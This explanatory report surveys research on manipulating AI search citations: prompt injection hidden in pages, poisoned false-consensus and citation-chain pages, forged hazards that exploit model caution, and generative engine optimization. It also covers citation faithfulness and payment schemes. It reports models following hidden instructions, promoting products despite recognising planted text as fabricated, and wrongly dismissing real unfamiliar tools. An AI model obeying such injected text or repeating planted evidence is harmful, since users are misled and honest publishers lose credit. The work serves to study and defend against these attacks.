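# How attackers manipulate the sources cited by AI search, and what this means for paying sources fairly

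## How AI search chooses and shows its sources

An AI search engine retrieves web pages for a question and has a language model write an answer from them, whereas a classic search engine returns a ranked list of links. Many statements in the answer have a citation next to them, which is a marker or link that names a web page as the source. Examples of AI search engines include ChatGPT's web search, Perplexity, Google's Gemini and the AI Overviews above Google's ordinary results. Google counts more than two billion users for AI Overviews alone, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026).

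Citations let readers check an answer. They also matter to website owners, because people often read an AI answer instead of visiting the site, and because some AI companies have begun to pay publishers whose pages they use. People therefore have reasons to interfere with the choice of sources. Some rewrite honest pages so that AI search selects them more often. Others publish falsehoods for it to repeat, or try to get false claims attributed to a trusted site.

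### One question, four steps

Suppose someone asks when the bridge in Elmford, an invented town, opened to traffic. The engine usually rewrites the question into one or more searches of its own. Google's documentation describes a "query fan-out" in which AI Overviews may run several related searches, as Mehri, Mehrbod and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO*. For *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked the live version of ChatGPT 80 questions, 20 times each, and recorded the data its servers sent out during each answer. Under the GPT-5.5 Instant setting, none of the 1,600 runs searched for the user's exact wording, and about 70 percent of the runs on Chinese questions searched in English only.

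Retrieval, the step that finds candidate pages, then returned about 23 main candidates per run. These varied widely between runs. Of all the pages found for a question, 44.5 percent appeared in only one of 20 runs, and only 7.7 percent appeared in 14 or more. The owner of a page about Elmford controls its words and title, which sites carry it, how many similar pages there are, and whether the engine's crawler may read it, but cannot see the rewritten searches.

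A model called a reranker then reorders the retrieved pages and selects the few that the language model will read. Companies disclose little about this step. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes a laboratory system with a standard design, in which a word-matching formula fetched 30 passages for each question, a reranker reordered them, and the language model received the top five. A reranker of this type compares a page's text with the question, so the page's owner can tailor the text to it, for instance by opening with a plain sentence that gives the date.

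In the third step, the engine gives the language model the remaining texts, the user's question and the company's own instructions, and the model uses them to write an answer. Outsiders can influence the answer most at this step, because the page owner's sentences are in the same input as the company's instructions.

In the last step, the model chooses which pages to cite. When several pages support the same fact, it cites only some of them. *CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) isolated this choice in an experiment. An agent built on GPT-5.4 searched the real web for 129 everyday questions. The researchers then changed the order or text of the pages it had found, kept the rest of each transcript fixed, and had the model write the final answer again. They tested 113 pairs of pages in which both pages supported the same fact. Presenting one page with headings and lists instead of continuous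 prose gained it an average of half a citation per answer (95 percent interval 0.20 to 0.84), while the other page lost almost none. The page with headings and lists was also 4.5 percentage points more likely to be cited at all, but a study of this size cannot distinguish that effect from zero.

A page's position in the result list affects its chance of being cited less than the raw citation rates suggest. Pages at the top of the list were cited 85 percent of the time, and pages in fifth place 43 percent. But when Selvam and Ghosh swapped two matched pages, the rate changed by only 7.9 percentage points in the main experiment and not at all in a second set of questions. Most of the raw gap is probably due to better pages ranking higher.

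### The marker is part of the text

In most AI search systems, the language model generates citations the same way it generates the rest of the answer. It produces text in small pieces called tokens, picking each one according to probabilities, and a citation marker is usually just more tokens. After "opened in 1932", for example, the next token could be an opening bracket or a full stop. If the model picks the bracket, a citation begins. The marker is therefore not a record of which page the system was using when it wrote the sentence, although it is natural to read it that way.

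van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked at exactly this choice inside a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran each question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one of the same form. Then they copied internal activations from one run into the other and measured how far the preference for the bracket moved. Much of the early work came from matching a name in the document with the same name in the question. If the citation recorded use, the model's internal state at the answer word ought to have been decisive, and it was not among the strongest influences. This is one small model answering single-fact questions. It establishes that a model can choose its citations by a shortcut running alongside the writing of the answer, and leaves open how much larger systems do so.

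Some systems add the citations in a second pass over the finished draft, but this does not help much. *CiteShade* (2026) points out that under either design, a citation does not have to identify the page that led the system to make the statement.

The source lists on live products have the same weakness. Mehri and colleagues, who run a company that sells measurements of visibility in AI search, examined answers they captured in July 2026. In 77 responses from Perplexity's API, all 1,150 pages in the field labelled as search results also appeared in the citation list, which suggests that the field merely duplicates the citations. In their ChatGPT captures, only 5 of 604 cited URLs appeared among the displayed search results. The data stream that Jiang and colleagues recorded shows more, but it too contains only what OpenAI chooses to send. Outsiders currently have no dependable record of what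 the model read.

### Three pages, three kinds of credit

In the Elmford example, the engine's answer is "The bridge opened in 1932", with a marker pointing to a tourist site. The model had three pages in its input.

| Page | Content | Cited? | Supports "1932"? | Answer without this page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tourist site | Praises the view from the bridge; a photo caption reads "Elmford market, 1932" | Yes | No | 1932 |
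| County archive | Lists the road bridge (1932) and the railway bridge (1934) | No | Yes | 1932 |
| Resident's blog | Explains that "the bridge" always means the road bridge; gives no dates | No | No | 1934 |

The model did not need the archive because both dates were in its training data, but it needed the blog to identify which bridge people mean. Support depends only on a page's text and the statement, so the archive supports the date whether or not the model used it. Causal influence is how much the answer would change if the page were missing from what the model read, and only the blog had any. Source attribution, which assigns credit for an answer to its sources, can be based on citation, support or causal influence. A compensation scheme, which turns such credit or use into payments, would pay the tourist site if it went by citation, the archive if it went by support, and the blog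 if it went by causal influence.

Wallat and colleagues reserve the word "faithful" for a citation that passes every test at once: the page was among those retrieved, its text supports the statement, and it causally affected the statement. Automatic checks of citation quality usually cover support alone, since that needs only the answer and the page. Influence requires an intervention. The direct way is to remove a page, run the model again and compare. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, write the influence of page $r_i$ as

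$$I(r_i)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid q,R)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid q,R\setminus\{r_i\})\big)$$

where $q$ is the question, $R$ the set of retrieved pages and $p$ the probabilities the model gives to possible outputs. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another, and it equals zero if taking the page away changes nothing. Two pages that carry the same fact can therefore both score zero, because each covers for the other, a difficulty that the Shapley value (a page's average added value over all orders of joining) was designed to handle.

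Faizan and Alharthi had no access to these probabilities, so they counted changed words and changed citations instead. In their worked example, a question about the nationality of two film directors, the citations looked clean, but one cited page had only weak influence and seven uncited pages shifted the output. The count of seven needs some discounting because their rule calls a page influential if it scores at or above the median for that question, which always flags about half the pages. The example shows that citations and influence can differ, but gives little indication of how much.

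A different kind of test measures how easily a citation can be moved to another source. Wallat and colleagues copied a short phrase from a model's answer, added it to a passage the model had not cited, and asked the question again. The model, Command R+, cited the altered passage in up to 57 percent of the cases they scored. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control without the copied words. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited the article on Ledger. When the researchers pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary instead, although the article on Ledger was still in the input.

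This happened for 52 of 371 statements (about one in seven) on a set of Wikipedia questions, and for 2.9 percent of statements on a set built from ordinary web text. The two studies used different models and counting rules, so the drop from 57 percent is not evidence of progress. The web figure is probably the better guide to AI search.

### Errors that need no attacker

The best-known early test of live products is *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025. Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers. They gave an excerpt from each article to eight AI search tools, 1,600 queries in all, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. For every excerpt, an ordinary Google search returned the original in its first three results. The AI tools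 seldom declined to answer when they lacked the correct information. They also invented links and credited syndicated or copied versions of articles. A licensing deal between a publisher and an AI company did not guarantee a correct citation. The products have since changed greatly and the test is now mostly of historical interest, but crediting copies is a problem for any scheme that pays by citation.

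Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, asked how many pages an AI search engine reads without crediting them. They used about 14,000 answers from eleven search models by OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, collected in March and April 2025 on LMArena, a site where people compare two models' answers to the same question. For each answer, they subtracted the number of distinct pages cited from the number in the model's search log, ignoring citations that were not in the log. The median Perplexity answer had ten pages in its log and cited five, while the median Gemini answer had four and cited none. 92 percent of Gemini's answers had no clickable source.

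Strauss and colleagues used a regression to estimate how many pages each model visited but did not cite for a typical current-affairs question. The gap was 3.1 pages for Perplexity, 3.0 for Gemini and 0.2 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. They distrust the GPT-4o figure because 7% of its citations pointed to pages missing from its own log, so OpenAI had probably trimmed the log to little more than the cited pages. In their more informative comparison of models on identical questions, each extra page visited brought between 0.19 and 0.45 extra citations. This rate varied more among one company's models than between companies, so it looks like a design decision.

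The audit defines "exploitation" as the number of pages the model visited minus the number it cited. This assumes that every page in the log was relevant and that the model read it, so an uncited page counts as uncredited even if it had no effect on the answer. The measure is useful for a publisher who wants payment per visit, but it does not measure how much each page influenced the answer.

Such counts go out of date quickly, and newer ones disagree with each other. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), which draws on 396,188 citations, finds that Gemini cites 10.1 pages per answer and that only 15.6 percent of its answers lack a citation. It also finds that Perplexity cites nothing in 96 percent of its answers, whereas *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) finds that Perplexity averages 16.4 citations per answer, the most of the three engines it covers. Mehri and colleagues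 offer a general explanation for such disagreements, which is that each figure averages over a different mix of questions, days and ways of accessing the engine.

When Mehri and colleagues sent Google the same query twice on one day, about a third of the web addresses cited the first time were missing the second time. Even if a page doesn't appear in any of three checks, the usual 95 percent confidence interval still includes the possibility that the engine cites it more than half the time.

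The largest recent study of whether cited pages support AI search answers comes from Xu and colleagues. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, they sent 55,393 trending queries to Google from a US location. AI Overviews appeared for 13.7 percent of all the queries and 64.7 percent of those phrased as questions. The team saved each overview and the text of the pages it cited. A language model then split the overviews into 98,020 single claims and checked each claim against that text. Human annotators agreed with 98 of 100 sampled verdicts from the model.

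The cited pages failed to support 11.0 percent of the claims. For 7.0 percent, no cited page mentioned the matter; for 2.7 percent, a cited page contradicted the claim; and for 1.4 percent, the cited pages disagreed with each other. The true rate could be lower, because the team did not read Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and similar sites. If those sites supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to 5.3 percent. Weather queries also inflated the count, since forecasts had changed before the crawler collected the pages. But the count omits misplaced citations, because a claim passed if any page cited in the overview supported it, even if the claim's own marker pointed to a different page.

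The 11 percent figure applies to each claim, and the average overview made about 13 claims. Every claim had support in only 41.9 percent of the overviews that the team could verify. Oumi, an AI startup, got a similar figure with a different method, asking Google questions with known answers. Its analysis with the New York Times covered 4,326 searches, according to Search Engine Land. About 91 percent of the Gemini 3 overviews it could assess gave the correct answer, but only 39 percent were both correct and fully supported by their cited pages.

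Better sources would not fix this, since Xu and colleagues found that a source's quality is largely independent of whether it supports the claim it is cited for. They also found that 29.8 percent of the cited domains did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same query. A site's Google ranking is therefore a poor guide to whether an overview will cite it, and overviews can cite pages that ordinary search would have kept out of view. At least half of the cited pages carried display advertising, so their owners lose income when the overview makes a visit unnecessary.

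### What attackers want and what they can do

Security researchers describe an attack by its threat model, which states the attacker's goal and capabilities. An attacker targeting AI search may want a page cited, a product recommended or a false statement repeated. Another goal is citation laundering, where the model credits a false claim to a trusted page that does not support it. Once an AI company pays per citation, the payment becomes a goal too, and it attracts people who have no message to spread or product to sell. A misplaced citation marker then moves income from one publisher to another, even if no reader notices.

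Prompt injection and poisoning are two recurring techniques. Prompt injection is text in a page that the model treats as an instruction instead of as information, such as a line on the Elmford tourist site telling AI systems to recommend a certain hotel. It can work because the model receives the page and the company's instructions as one stream of text. Poisoning means publishing false content so that a system will retrieve and repeat it, such as a page stating that the bridge opened in 1927. Because a poisoned page needs no instruction and looks like any other source, a filter that searches for commands will let it through. Generative engine optimization (GEO) means rewriting a page so that AI search is more likely to use and cite it. It need not involve commands or falsehoods, and many businesses practise it openly.

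The weakest realistic attacker is an ordinary member of the public, who can publish pages, ask the engine questions and read the answers, but has no access to the engine's index, instructions or model. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) reports that citations on ten AI search platforms concentrate on recurring domains, many of which accept posts from ordinary accounts. An attacker without an established website can therefore post on one of these domains instead.

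Many laboratory studies grant more than this. They place the attacker's page directly in the model's input and so skip retrieval and reranking. For a page that the model can cite only after reading it,

$$P(\text{cited})=P(\text{read})\times P(\text{cited}\mid\text{read})$$

and such experiments measure only the second factor. If a doctored page wins the citation in 60 percent of laboratory trials but reaches the model in 5 percent of real searches, it will earn a citation in 3 percent of them. Mehri and colleagues warn that even the second factor may not carry over to a live engine, where the other pages in the input and their order keep changing.

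## Pages written to make the model favour one product or site

When someone asks an AI search engine which camera to buy, the model chooses between pages whose owners compete with each other. Each owner can gain by adding text that sways the model, even if no human visitor sees it. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, named this a preference manipulation attack and tested it on live products. Those products ran on models from early 2024, so the results are dated, but they show how such an attack works and how it affects competitors.

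### Experiments on the search engines of 2024

The team put 50 dummy pages advertising invented cameras, books and news stories on its own web domain, and added attack text to some of them. It then asked Perplexity and Bing Copilot, Microsoft's AI search engine, to look for the products on that domain and recommend one. A real shopper would not name the domain, but the dummy pages ranked too low to appear otherwise, and this setup kept the attacks out of other people's search results.

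The attack text took several forms. The most effective against search engines was a passage formatted to look like a message from the software that runs the model. It instructed the model to recommend only this product and keep the message secret, and tiny white lettering hid it from human visitors. Another form greeted the assistant by name and praised the product. A third accused rival providers of serious misconduct. The team used it mainly for plugins, which are external tools that a chatbot can call, such as a news service.

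Nestaas and colleagues conclude that some attacks work without explicit instructions, but their published examples only partly support this. The text with a greeting to the assistant also includes a request to hide the message, and the text with slander about rival plugins ends with an instruction about which one to use. An ordinary boast about being the best news source did not affect the model's choice of plugin.

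Their best-known result concerns two similar invented cameras. Without an attack, Bing always recommended both. After the team added a hidden instruction to camera A's page, Bing recommended A 2.5 times as often as B. Because Bing had already been recommending A every time, the gap came entirely from B's rate falling to 40 percent or less. If citations had changed in the same way, a fixed fee per citation would have earned A's owner nothing extra, but a fixed sum divided among the cited pages would have moved part of B's share to A.

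The attack also helped invented cameras compete with real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. Bing recommended the invented cameras 34.0 percent of the time without the attack and 59.4 percent with it, slightly above the 57.9 percent for the real cameras. In separate tests of plugins, GPT-4 became 2 to 8 times as likely to choose a news plugin with attack text in its description as a competing one. The model went from never choosing some plugins to choosing them for more than 90 percent of requests.

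Attack text can also promote a site other than the one it appears on. In one test, a news page contained instructions for Bing to report only stories from a different, invented newspaper. This worked in at most 25 percent of trials, compared with 95 to 100 percent for direct attacks. In 80 percent of the successes, the page containing the instructions influenced Bing's answer but was not mentioned or cited, so a reader who checked the citations would not have found it.

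Only one of these tests used an ordinary question that did not name a domain. The researchers added a footnote to their laboratory's page on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The footnote claimed that the page was the only reliable source about the laboratory. They then asked Perplexity about the laboratory, using three models. In all 23 runs where the model read the page, the answer repeated the claim, and in 17 of them it did not cite the laboratory's official website. The GitHub page already ranked near the top for this question. A lower-ranked page might also have reached the model, since about half of Bing Copilot's searches on popular topics retrieved at least one page ranked below tenth in Bing's index.

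*Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2024) measured the order in which an answer mentions products. The researchers collected manufacturers' real web pages for 50 product categories, with eight brands in each. For each category, a language model received all eight pages in random order and had to write a paragraph about every product. The first product in the answer scored 8, the second 7 and so on, while a missing product scored 0. A second language model then wrote attack text for the top of the page of the product with the lowest average score in each category, and revised the text based on how the score changed.

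They reported the gain as a share of the distance to the top score:

$$\text{share of gap closed}=\frac{S_{\text{after}}-S_{\text{before}}}{8-S_{\text{before}}}$$

A product whose average score rises from 2 to 7, for instance, has closed five sixths of the gap.

| Model | Average gain in score | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 6.02 | 96% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5.00 | 83% |
| Mixtral 8x22 | 4.13 | 76% |
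| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.38 | 58% |
| Perplexity's Sonar Large Online | 2.89 | 54% |

GPT-4 Turbo's result is surprising because, without an attack, the model ordered products largely by brand name, and the content of their pages had little effect. Instructions placed in that content could still change the order. Pfrommer and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions makes them sensitive to anything resembling an instruction, wherever it appears.

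The last row of the table shows the test on a deployed system. The researchers repeated each attack text they had developed against GPT-4 Turbo 15 times in a copy of the product's page, and put the copies on a web server. They could not automate tests on Perplexity's full search product, so they used Sonar Large Online, a Perplexity model that could open web pages, and listed the page addresses in the prompt. The attacks also worked on this model, moving products up by almost three places on average. But the survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) notes that the test skipped retrieval, and the evidence from the full product is only a few anecdotes.

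### What happens when every site attacks

Nestaas and colleagues also tested four competing products, varying how many of their pages carried attack text. Adding attack text helped a product that had none, no matter how many rivals already used it. But as more pages contained attack text, all the products received fewer recommendations than if none had used it. Claude 3 Opus, which Perplexity offered as an option, often refused to recommend anything when it encountered several attacks.

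This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party does better by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, but all do worse when everyone acts that way. Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, gives a mathematical model of it. Two sites sell the same product and share a market worth 1 per round. An attack costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$. If only one site's attack succeeds, that site takes the whole market. If both succeed, the sites share a market that has shrunk to a fraction $\beta$ of its value, because the answers have become worse and users trust them less. If no attack succeeds, the sites share the full market equally. The average payoffs per round are

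$$R=\tfrac12,\qquad T=\tfrac{1+p}{2}-c,\qquad S=\tfrac{1-p}{2},\qquad Q=\tfrac12-\tfrac{(1-\beta)p^2}{2}-c$$

where $R$ is what each site earns if neither attacks, $T$ is the payoff of a lone attacker, $S$ that of its victim, and $Q$ what each earns if both attack. The table below applies these formulas to invented values: a market worth 100 per round, attacks that cost 5 and succeed half the time, and a market that loses 80 percent of its value when both succeed.

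| | Site B refrains | Site B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Site A refrains** | A earns 50, B earns 50 | A earns 25, B earns 70 |
| **Site A attacks** | A earns 70, B earns 25 | A earns 35, B earns 35 |

Attacking raises A's earnings from 50 to 70 if B refrains, and from 25 to 35 if B attacks. A therefore earns more by attacking whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both sites attack and earn 35 each, although each would have earned 50 if both had refrained.

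Repetition can change this, because a site that attacks today may face retaliation tomorrow. Let $\delta$ be the value a site puts today on one unit of profit in the next round, so that a patient site has a $\delta$ close to 1. Suppose that after the first attack, both sites attack forever, a strategy that game theorists call grim trigger. A site that always refrains earns $R/(1-\delta)$ in total. A site that attacks earns $T$ once and $Q$ in every later round, or $T+\delta Q/(1-\delta)$. Refraining is at least as good when

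$$\delta\ \ge\ \frac{T-R}{T-Q}=\frac{p-2c}{p+(1-\beta)p^2}$$

With the values in the table, the threshold is 0.57. Under tit-for-tat, where the victim retaliates once and then forgives, the condition becomes $\delta\ge 1-2c/p$, which gives 0.80, so this milder punishment works only on more patient sites. The model therefore predicts that sites will hold back when they care about future profits and attacks are expensive. Under grim trigger, they are also more likely to hold back if mutual attacks badly damage the market.

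Hu finds that a defence that makes attacks less successful can also encourage them. For a site with a $\delta$ of 0.55 and the other values from the table, the grim-trigger threshold is 0.53 when attacks succeed 80 percent of the time, so the site refrains. If a better filter cuts the success rate to 50 percent, the threshold rises to 0.57 and the site attacks. Less successful attacks do less damage when both sites use them, so the threat of endless retaliation deters less. Cutting the success rate to 20 percent lowers the threshold to 0.43, and the site refrains again.

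The model's assumptions favour restraint. Each site learns after every round whether the other attacked, but real site owners see only rankings, citations and visitor numbers. Hu acknowledges that such perfect monitoring is the best case for cooperation. Attacks are also cheap. Hu reports that Pfrommer and colleagues spent about $15 to $450 on model fees, depending on the provider. If a group of search questions is worth $100,000 in profit per round, a $15 attack costs 0.00015 of that profit. With a success rate of one half, tit-for-tat then requires a $\delta$ of 0.9994, which hardly any business has.

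When sites differ, whether restraint lasts depends on the site with the most to gain from attacking. A spammer who can abandon one domain and register another has little future income to protect. The model is therefore more useful for explaining why attacks would spread than for arguing that sites will hold back.

### False evidence now works better than hidden commands

The best current evidence comes from *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, June 2026), a laboratory study that tested whether attack pages could get 13 models to recommend an invented brand. The researchers wrote 44 questions, such as which password manager to use, divided equally between health, finance, law and consumer technology. Each model could search any number of times. A program between the model and the web returned ten stored Google results per search, replacing either the first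 result or the first three with attack pages.

The test ran every model on each question under six kinds of attack, 264 cases in all. GPT-5.4-mini judged whether the final answer recommended the brand. In 572 control runs without attack pages, no model recommended it.

| Attack | What the model received | Average success | Highest for any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | Commands in parts of the page that visitors cannot see | 0.3% | 2.3% |
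| Hidden claim | False facts in the same invisible parts | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| Misleading summary | Praise in the search result's short summary, but not on the page | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| Forged authority | One page posing as an institution or expert | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| False consensus | Three pages of different types that seem to agree independently | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Citation chain | A forged authority, a review citing it, and a forum post citing both | 37.2% | 75.0% |

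Hidden instructions, the strongest attack on search engines in 2024, failed completely against 11 of the 13 models. Attacks that gave the model false reasons to prefer the brand worked far better. Even if a model learns to ignore commands in web pages, it still has to rely on the information in those pages to answer questions from them.

The choice of model mattered even more than the type of attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the invented brand, and GPT-5.4-mini did so in two of 264 cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended it in 12.5 percent of cases overall, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 21.2 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in 31.4 percent. Models from the same company can therefore differ widely, and Chen and colleagues warn that users of cheaper versions may get weaker protection without knowing it.

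They examined Gemini 3 Flash more closely to find out why several pages work better than one. The false-consensus attack succeeded in 39 percent of cases with one apparently independent page, 55 percent with two and 77 percent with three. Repeating the same institutional page did not help the attack, and neither did a higher position in the results. A prompt that told the model to check its sources and distrust web content reduced the overall attack success rate for Gemini 3 Flash only from 31.4 to 24.6 percent. It worked better for MiniMax-M2.7, whose rate fell from 17.4 to 6.1 percent.

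These rates could be too high for live search, because the program guaranteed that the model's first search returned an attack page. They could also be too low, because the researchers did not adapt the pages to each model, as a determined attacker would. The yes-or-no count also leaves out smaller effects, such as the 15 percent of failed citation-chain attacks in which the answer still moved noticeably towards the attacker's claim. The study counted recommendations, so it does not show how many citations the attack pages would have gained, or how much money they would have earned under a payment scheme.

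GPT-5.4-mini's good result did not carry over to a different task. Chen and colleagues asked the models which add-on a user should install for an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for the user, and gave them three pages recommending an add-on that did not exist. GPT-5.4-mini recommended it in 17 of 18 cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. But in eight of ten searches without any attack, Claude also wrongly dismissed a real agent program called OpenClaw or its add-ons. Some of its resistance may come from a general tendency to reject unfamiliar names, which would also hurt honest newcomers.

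A low success rate against fixed attack pages can also understate what an attacker could achieve by repeatedly revising a page. In *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) saved the pages that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 found when asked to recommend restaurants, hotels and similar businesses. They picked a real business that the model had left out or ranked last, and edited one saved page that mentioned it. An attacking model read each new answer and revised the edit, up to 20 times, while the other pages stayed the same.

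The main test tried 23 techniques on two questions. No first attempt put the business at the top of Sonnet 5's list, but 26 percent of trials succeeded within 20 attempts. For Haiku 4.5, 13 percent of trials succeeded on the first attempt and 61 percent within 20. The business never came first in 160 replays of the unedited pages. Visible false claims about rankings put the business first in 83 percent of trials and visible commands did so in 17 percent, the same pattern that Chen and colleagues found.

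The study covers only four questions, and a real attacker cannot keep the competing pages from changing. Some of the successes were also hard to repeat. When Caville and colleagues tried the winning edits again in new sessions, Sonnet 5 put the business first only 58 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for Haiku 4.5.

Models that resist one kind of false evidence may be the most exposed to another. In *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads*, Davidson, Šakota and colleagues (2026) designed a laboratory attack that exploits a model's caution. The attacker plants web pages warning of a dangerous substance that does not exist, and a product listing truthfully states that the product does not contain it. A model that looks up the substance may then favour the one product listed as free of it and mark down all the others.

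The researchers gave each model seven listings, supplied the planted text as a search result, and measured how often the attacker's item reached the top two places. Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro were vulnerable for most of the four listing types (beauty products, supplements, jobs and rental homes), while GPT-5.4 and the Grok models mostly resisted. In a separate test, the vulnerable models were also among the most likely to search for the unknown word.

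When asked directly whether the substance was real, most models correctly identified it as fake, but they almost never flagged it while ranking products. In one case, Claude Opus 4.8 described the planted text as fabricated and still promoted the product. Telling models to treat every unfamiliar term as suspect would not solve the problem, because they also had trouble distinguishing the invented terms from real ones that had appeared since February 2026.

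Website rules do little to prevent this manipulation. Davidson and colleagues reviewed the policies of 15 platforms that host listings. All require sellers to be truthful about their own products, and this listing meets that requirement, but none forbids text designed to steer an AI system that reads the page.

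## Accurate pages rewritten to be cited more often

Site owners can get accurate pages cited more often by changing how they present the information, a practice called generative engine optimization (GEO). Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues named the practice in *GEO* (2023) and ran the first large experiment on it. Some security researchers now class the same edits as attacks and build defences against them. These defences have to distinguish rewritten pages from pages that were already well written, and honest publishers lose citations when the defences get this wrong.

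### The first GEO experiment

Aggarwal and colleagues collected 10,000 questions. For each, they gave GPT-3.5-turbo the top five Google results and had it write five answers. They then changed one of the pages in nine ways, for example by adding quotations or repeating keywords, and compared the new answers with the old ones.

*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* measures visibility mainly as a page's share of the answer. If a 100-word answer attributes 20 words to the Elmford archive, the archive's share is 20 percent. A position-adjusted version gives less weight to later words, on the assumption that readers pay more attention to the beginning. For a second score, called subjective impression, a language model judges the page's presence in the answer. The table gives the paper's average shares in percent.

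| Edit | Position-adjusted share | Subjective impression |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | 19.3 |
| Repeat keywords | 17.7 | 20.2 |
| Add references | 24.6 | 21.9 |
| Improve fluency | 24.7 | 21.9 |
| Add statistics | 25.2 | 23.7 |
| Add quotations | 27.2 | 24.7 |

Marketers often promise "up to 40 percent" more visibility from GEO. That figure comes from the last row, where 27.2 is 41 percent more than 19.3. It measures the growth in a page's share of the text when the model was already reading that page. It doesn't measure whether a search would find the page or whether anyone would visit it. The shares of the five pages add up to 100, so any gain for one page comes from the others. With added references, the page in fifth place gained 115.1 percent and the page in first place lost 30.3 percent.

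The edits can work on an accurate page because many change only its form. The Elmford archive could replace its list of dates with the sentence "The road bridge opened in 1932" and quote the engineer's report it already holds. Adding statistics or quotations is riskier, because a language model told to add them may invent them. The first experiment did not strictly require the additions to be true.

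### Automated optimizers

Later tools learn what to change. AutoGEO compares many pairs of pages, summarizes what the answering model seems to prefer, and rewrites the whole page to match. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026) first asked why models leave pages uncited. They collected 949 pairs in which a model had cited one retrieved page and ignored another, and had a language model diagnose each failure. In 65.5 percent of the pairs, the ignored page did not fit the question, often because it lacked the necessary information. Another 23.6 percent had technical faults, such as text that the engine could not extract. Only 5.4 percent contained the right information but presented it badly, which is the problem that GEO's best-known stylistic edits address.

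Their own tool, AgentGEO, first generates an answer. If the answer does not cite the page, the tool compares the page with a cited competitor, picks a likely cause and edits a copy. It tests the copy and tries again if necessary, then merges the successful edits from 20 training questions into the real page.

Tian and colleagues tested each finished page on 40 new questions. With GPT-4.1-mini writing the answers, AgentGEO raised the share of questions for which the model cited the page from 56.6 to 79.5 percent, while changing about 5 percent of the content. AutoGEO changed about 25 percent of the content and lowered the citation rate in five of ten topics. Its overall rate was 68.8 percent, below the 71.1 percent achieved by simply making the text easier to understand. In a smaller test with the stronger GPT-4.1, AgentGEO's gain shrank to 7.8 percentage points.

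These tests placed the page directly in the model's input. A separate test first ranked the page against 50 others using a standard word-matching formula, and only the top ten reached the model.

| | Original page | After AgentGEO |
|---|---|---|
| Model reads the page | 51.7% | 67.4% |
| Model cites the page, if it reads it | 85.2% | 89.4% |
| Model cites the page overall | 43.6% | 59.8% |

Most of the improvement came from retrieval. Editing a page made it much more likely to reach the model, but only slightly more likely to be cited once it did.

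The researchers also tested ChatGPT's web search with GPT-5-mini on 160 questions. The citation rate was 48 percent for the edited pages and 39 percent for the originals. They had to tell ChatGPT to open the pages, so this test on a live product also skipped retrieval.

An edited page may not stay accurate. Tian and colleagues measured how much of the original text survived, which does not show whether the additions are true. In one case, AgentGEO added course descriptions, prerequisites and learning outcomes to a university's page on machine learning. Any of these could be wrong even if the page had a high similarity score. The model still cited Coursera, a large course platform, instead of the university's page. Tian and colleagues suggest that the model favours well-known sources for reasons that no edit to the page can overcome.

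### Do the gains hold up?

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested the edits on more than 1,900 questions and 16,000 documents across six subject areas. Three involved recommending products (retail goods, video games and books), and three involved answering questions from web pages, news and debates. The researchers measured how many places earlier an answer cited a page after the edit.

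Only three of 54 combinations of edit and subject area produced a statistically significant improvement with GPT-4o-mini, all in product recommendation, and none did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The most successful edit put a summary for AI readers at the top of retail pages. It moved their citations forward by an average of 0.36 places, though 61.0 percent of the pages kept their place and 12.8 percent fell. Adding statistics to debate pages moved their citations back by 0.80 places.

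Moving an unedited page to the top of the model's input had a much larger effect, 2.77 places for retail pages and 0.70 for news. Puerto and colleagues conclude that ordinary search ranking still matters more than rewriting. That conclusion may not apply to newer systems, since position had little effect on whether GPT-5.4 cited a page in the *CITECHOICE* experiment. However, Puerto and colleagues measured how early a page was cited, so the two results are not directly comparable.

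The results conflict with the first GEO experiment partly because the studies used different measures, and an answer can devote more words to a page without citing it any sooner. Puerto and colleagues also say that the position-adjusted scores in that experiment generally fell, which is hard to reconcile with the rise from 19.3 to 27.2 when pages added quotations.

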